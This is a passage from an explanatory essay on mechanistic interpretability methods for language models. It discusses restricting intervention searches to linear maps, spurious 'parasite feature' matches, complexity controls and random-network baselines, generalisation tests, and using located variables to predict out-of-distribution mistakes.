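Much current work uses only linear maps. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how the language model Llama uses addition to reason about cyclic concepts, uses rotations to search for variables. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* is stricter, defining a representation in terms of linear maps that never increase the size of a difference between two states. This would rule out a map that works by magnifying small differences.

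One argument for the restriction, which Geiger, Harding and Icard mention, is that later parts of a system can probably use information easily if a linear map can read it. Researchers have also used linear maps to find variables for many tasks, including arithmetic, factual recall and grammar. These findings are weaker evidence than they look, because researchers who search only with linear maps can't find variables that such maps miss.

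There are also known exceptions. When researchers trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols, the networks represented each symbol as a direction and its position as the size of the value along that direction. If the sizes for the first three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01, a symbol that appears first and third has the value 1.01 along its direction. No rotation can separate the two appearances, because both are recorded along the same direction.

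Linear maps handle other cases more easily. Some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and numbers as points on a helix. A single direction can't capture a circle, but DAS can copy the whole plane that contains it. Sutter and colleagues point out that assuming linearity does not require each concept to have only one dimension.

### A linear map between unrelated concepts

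Even linear maps can produce a spurious match. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues start from the absurd hypothesis that the gender of a sentence's subject decides whether the next verb is singular or plural. A competent language model continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is", but the hypothesis predicts "are" for the second.

A hypothetical model's state includes two numbers. The first represents gender, −2 for masculine and 2 for feminine, and no later layer uses it. The second is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and it determines the verb. The sentence about the man gives (−2, −1), and the one about the woman gives (2, −1).

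A researcher copies the position along the direction midway between the two axes, with the woman as the source and the man as the base. This adds 2 to both numbers and produces (0, 1). The second number is now positive, so the model writes "are". When the source and base are swapped, the copy subtracts 2 from both numbers and produces (0, −3), so the model writes "is". The hypothesis predicts both outputs.

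Sutter and colleagues describe a feature as having an input side, which determines its value, and an output side, which determines its effect. A parasite feature takes its input side from one concept and its output side from another. The example resembles the toy network of Makelov, Lange and Nanda, in which a misleading direction combined a disconnected value with a dormant one. In Sutter and colleagues' example, however, the model always uses the value that changes the output, so a search for dormant parts may not reveal the problem.

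They used linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations and report finding parasite features in trained models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They also found directions of the kind these features rely on, such as one that adds a constant to the result of a sum. Restricting the maps to linear ones therefore rules out the lookup table in the theorem's proof but does not guarantee that a match reflects how the model works.

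The hypothesis in the example of the man and the woman would fail a simpler test. Without any intervention, the model writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter", so the hypothesis is wrong about the model's ordinary behaviour. An experimenter who tried only pairs with different genders would miss this.

### Complexity and controls

Another reply is to allow complex maps but count their complexity against them. Researchers faced the same choice with probes, and Sutter and colleagues list several proposals from that debate. One is Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which CausalGym has adapted to interventions. Others are to report accuracy at each level of complexity, or to measure how much information it takes to describe the probe together with its errors.

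None of these proposals settled the argument about probes. Suppose a linear map scores 90% and a four-layer map scores 99%. Whether the extra nine points come from the network or the map depends on how the network stores the variable, which is what the researcher wanted to find out. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. If there is good reason to think the network stores a variable linearly, they would restrict the maps. Otherwise, they see no way to avoid a trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

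Random networks are a useful control because they show how well a search can score when the network has learned nothing. A high score on a trained model is evidence about what the model learned only if the search scores clearly lower on a random network, as it did in the name task with unfamiliar names.

Joshi and colleagues cite a related finding that automatically written descriptions of sparse autoencoder features can score highly even when the underlying structure is random. They note that anyone who tests many hypotheses on high-dimensional data faces this risk, in any field.

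### Explanations that carry over to new cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but argue that a good explanation must do more than show that a network implements an algorithm. Researchers see only a small sample of what a network does, so a good explanation should also hold for cases they didn't use to find it.

The map for the two digits fails this test. Suppose the network can also compare 2 with 2. This input needs a new serial number, and the map has no entries for combinations that include it. To add them, we would have to work out the right answers ourselves. A variable that the network actually uses might extend to the new digit without our help, because the network would have to convert the digit into the form its later layers use.

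Geiger, Harding and Icard expect that the right restriction on maps will depend on the task and may differ between brains and artificial networks. They think linear maps are a reasonable choice insofar as they pick out parts that the system itself uses. They also warn that more powerful search methods will make the problem worse, because such methods can more easily find a variable that exists only on the examples used to locate it.

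The test of generalisation has an advantage over a fixed limit on complexity because it can also provide evidence for a non-linear map. If such a map still predicted the effects of interventions on new kinds of input, its complexity would be a weaker objection. In the name experiment, the non-linear map for the trained model did generalise to new names. But those names appeared in the same kinds of sentence, so the test inputs differed only slightly from the training examples.

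### Predicting mistakes from internal variables

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used variables found by intervention to predict whether a language model would answer unfamiliar questions correctly. To judge whether a price lies between two others, their algorithm compares it with each of them, then checks that both comparisons hold.

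Their main method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. Collect ordinary examples that the model answers correctly, and use DAS to locate the algorithm's variables in its state.
2. Run the model on a new question and note its answer.
3. Copy the located part of the state from this run into runs on several of the earlier examples.
4. Measure how strongly the model now gives the answer that it gave to the new question.

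If the answer carries over to many different examples, the model probably reached it through the usual variables, and the method predicts that the answer is correct. If not, something else about the question probably influenced the answer. A second method, value probing, trains a probe to distinguish a variable's values and treats an answer as less reliable when the state is close to the boundary between them.

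Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's confidence in its answers and with probes trained on activations chosen without causal analysis. They used five tasks, including the choice between two names, factual recall and exam questions. The changed versions of the tasks altered details that should not matter, such as the currency or the language of the names, but these changes made the model less accurate. None of the methods used correct answers for the changed versions.

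Each method's score was the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. On familiar inputs, the causal methods did about as well as using the model's confidence, or slightly better. On the changed inputs, counterfactual simulation improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods.

This is good evidence that the located variables are not just products of the search, because a map that had only memorised its training examples should not help predict mistakes on other examples. The evidence applies to variables that rotations can find and does not support matches that require a more complex map. It also does not show that only one algorithm fits. In the BERT experiment on "taxi" and "car", copying a part of the state worked whether that part held the relation between the words or just the words themselves, and a successful prediction would not show which it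 held.

The method should, however, expose a parasite feature like the one that links gender to verbs. When a researcher copies the feature from the sentence about the woman into the one about the man, the model writes "are", although it answered "is" for the sentence about the woman. Because the answers disagree, the method would mark a correct answer as probably wrong, and the feature would predict the model's mistakes poorly.
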